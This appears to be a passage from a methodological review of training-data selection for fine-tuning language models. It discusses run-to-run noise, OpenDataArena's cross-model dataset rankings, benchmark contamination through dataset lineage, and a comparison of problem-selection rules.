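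Some settings are much noisier. With OLMo3-7B and 5,000 random examples, GSM8K scores averaged 28.7 with a standard deviation of 12.1, whereas 1,000 random examples averaged 61.5. A drop that large is probably due more to answer format than to arithmetic. Detecting a 2-point gain over the 5,000-example baseline would take almost 300 runs per method.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures the noise from subset choice and from training seed separately, though for pretraining rather than fine-tuning. For random selections from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the standard deviation at the smaller scale was 0.26 points across subsets and 0.41 across training seeds. At the larger scale, it was 0.45 across subsets and 0.09 across seeds. These estimates are rough because each comes from only three values. Still, training three times on a single random subset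 at the larger scale would have given a noise estimate of 0.09 and missed most of the noise.

Using a new subset and a new training seed for every random run would fix this. A deterministic rule always selects the same subset from a given pool, but it would choose different examples if the pool changed slightly. Applying the rule to several random halves of the pool would show how much its result depends on the examples available.

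### OpenDataArena

*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is broader than most selection experiments. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on over 120 public datasets and tested them on 22 benchmarks, using the same training and testing procedure throughout. It included over 600 training runs, an average of fewer than two for each pair of model and dataset.

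One finding concerns whether a good dataset for one model is also good for the next. The team ranked the leading datasets by results on Qwen2.5 and again on Qwen3, and measured how well the rankings agreed:

| Subject | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|
| Mathematics | 0.90 |
| Science | 0.35 |
| Code | 0.28 |
| General | −0.32 |

The team suggests that Qwen3 had already learned what general datasets teach. Noise could also be part of the explanation, because general scores differed less between datasets, which makes their ranking less reliable.

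Datasets with longer answers gave better mathematics scores (a correlation of 0.81) but slightly worse coding scores (−0.29). As in the thought experiment with one-word answers, preferring long answers could therefore help with one target and hurt with another. Grades for the instruction alone predicted a dataset's value poorly, and clearer instructions even correlated with lower mathematics scores (−0.51). Grades that took the answer into account, such as correctness, tended to correlate with higher mathematics scores.

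The datasets are related to one another, and some also draw on the tests. The team traced the origins of 70 leading datasets and found a network of 411 datasets with 941 links between them. One mathematics dataset derived partly from the Omni-MATH benchmark, and one coding dataset derived partly from LiveCodeBench. Both are among the 22 benchmarks, so a high rank can partly reflect training on the test.

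### From ranking datasets to choosing examples

The follow-up, *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used the rankings to build new datasets. For mathematics, the team started with 11.4 million problems from highly ranked datasets and removed duplicates, overlaps with the tests and unusable questions. They then dropped problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in four attempts and problems that a stronger model failed five times. A teacher model wrote new solutions to the remaining 460,000, and a checking model verified the answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.1 after training on this set and 62.8 after training on the best existing dataset. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 68.8 and 65.9.

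All nine mathematics tests in this comparison were already part of OpenDataArena, so the same benchmarks were used to help choose the sources and then to evaluate the result. Removing overlapping questions prevents memorization, but it doesn't make the tests independent of how the sources were chosen. The new dataset also differs from its competitors in its problems, teacher model and checking, so its lead can't be attributed to the rule for choosing problems.

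Ranking whole datasets has the same limitation. A dataset comes with its own teacher, subjects, size and earlier filtering. OpenThoughts3 has answers averaging over 14,000 tokens and gives strong results, but those answers also come from a capable reasoning model. A pattern across datasets can even reverse within each one, as these invented scores show:

| Dataset | Average answer length | Score, longest half | Score, shortest half |
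|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P, weak teacher | 500 | 48 | 52 |
| Q, strong teacher | 5,000 | 68 | 72 |

The dataset with longer answers is 20 points better, yet a rule that picks the longest answers loses 4 points in both.

Testing a rule means using it to select a subset of a pool and comparing that subset with a random one from the same pool. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale. They used six methods to select sets of 100,000 problems from their mathematics pool, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

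| Method | Average on four tests |
|---|---:|
| Problems that Qwen3-8B failed four times | 44.7 |
| Highest DEITA complexity | 39.2 |
| Spread across clusters | 38.4 |
| Random | 37.2 |
| Answer probability | 31.9 |
| Predicted need for reasoning | 24.0 |

Choosing problems that the model failed to solve gave an average lead of 7.5 points over random selection. More than half of that lead comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and without that test the average lead is 3.9 points. On AIME 2025, the method scored slightly below random selection. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one subject, model, data pool and budget.

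The arena's team could run a much broader test by treating each of the 120 datasets as a pool, applying every rule to it, and training on the selected data with the existing procedure. Because so many of the datasets derive from the same sources, anyone using them to test a guide should hold out whole groups of related datasets rather than single ones.
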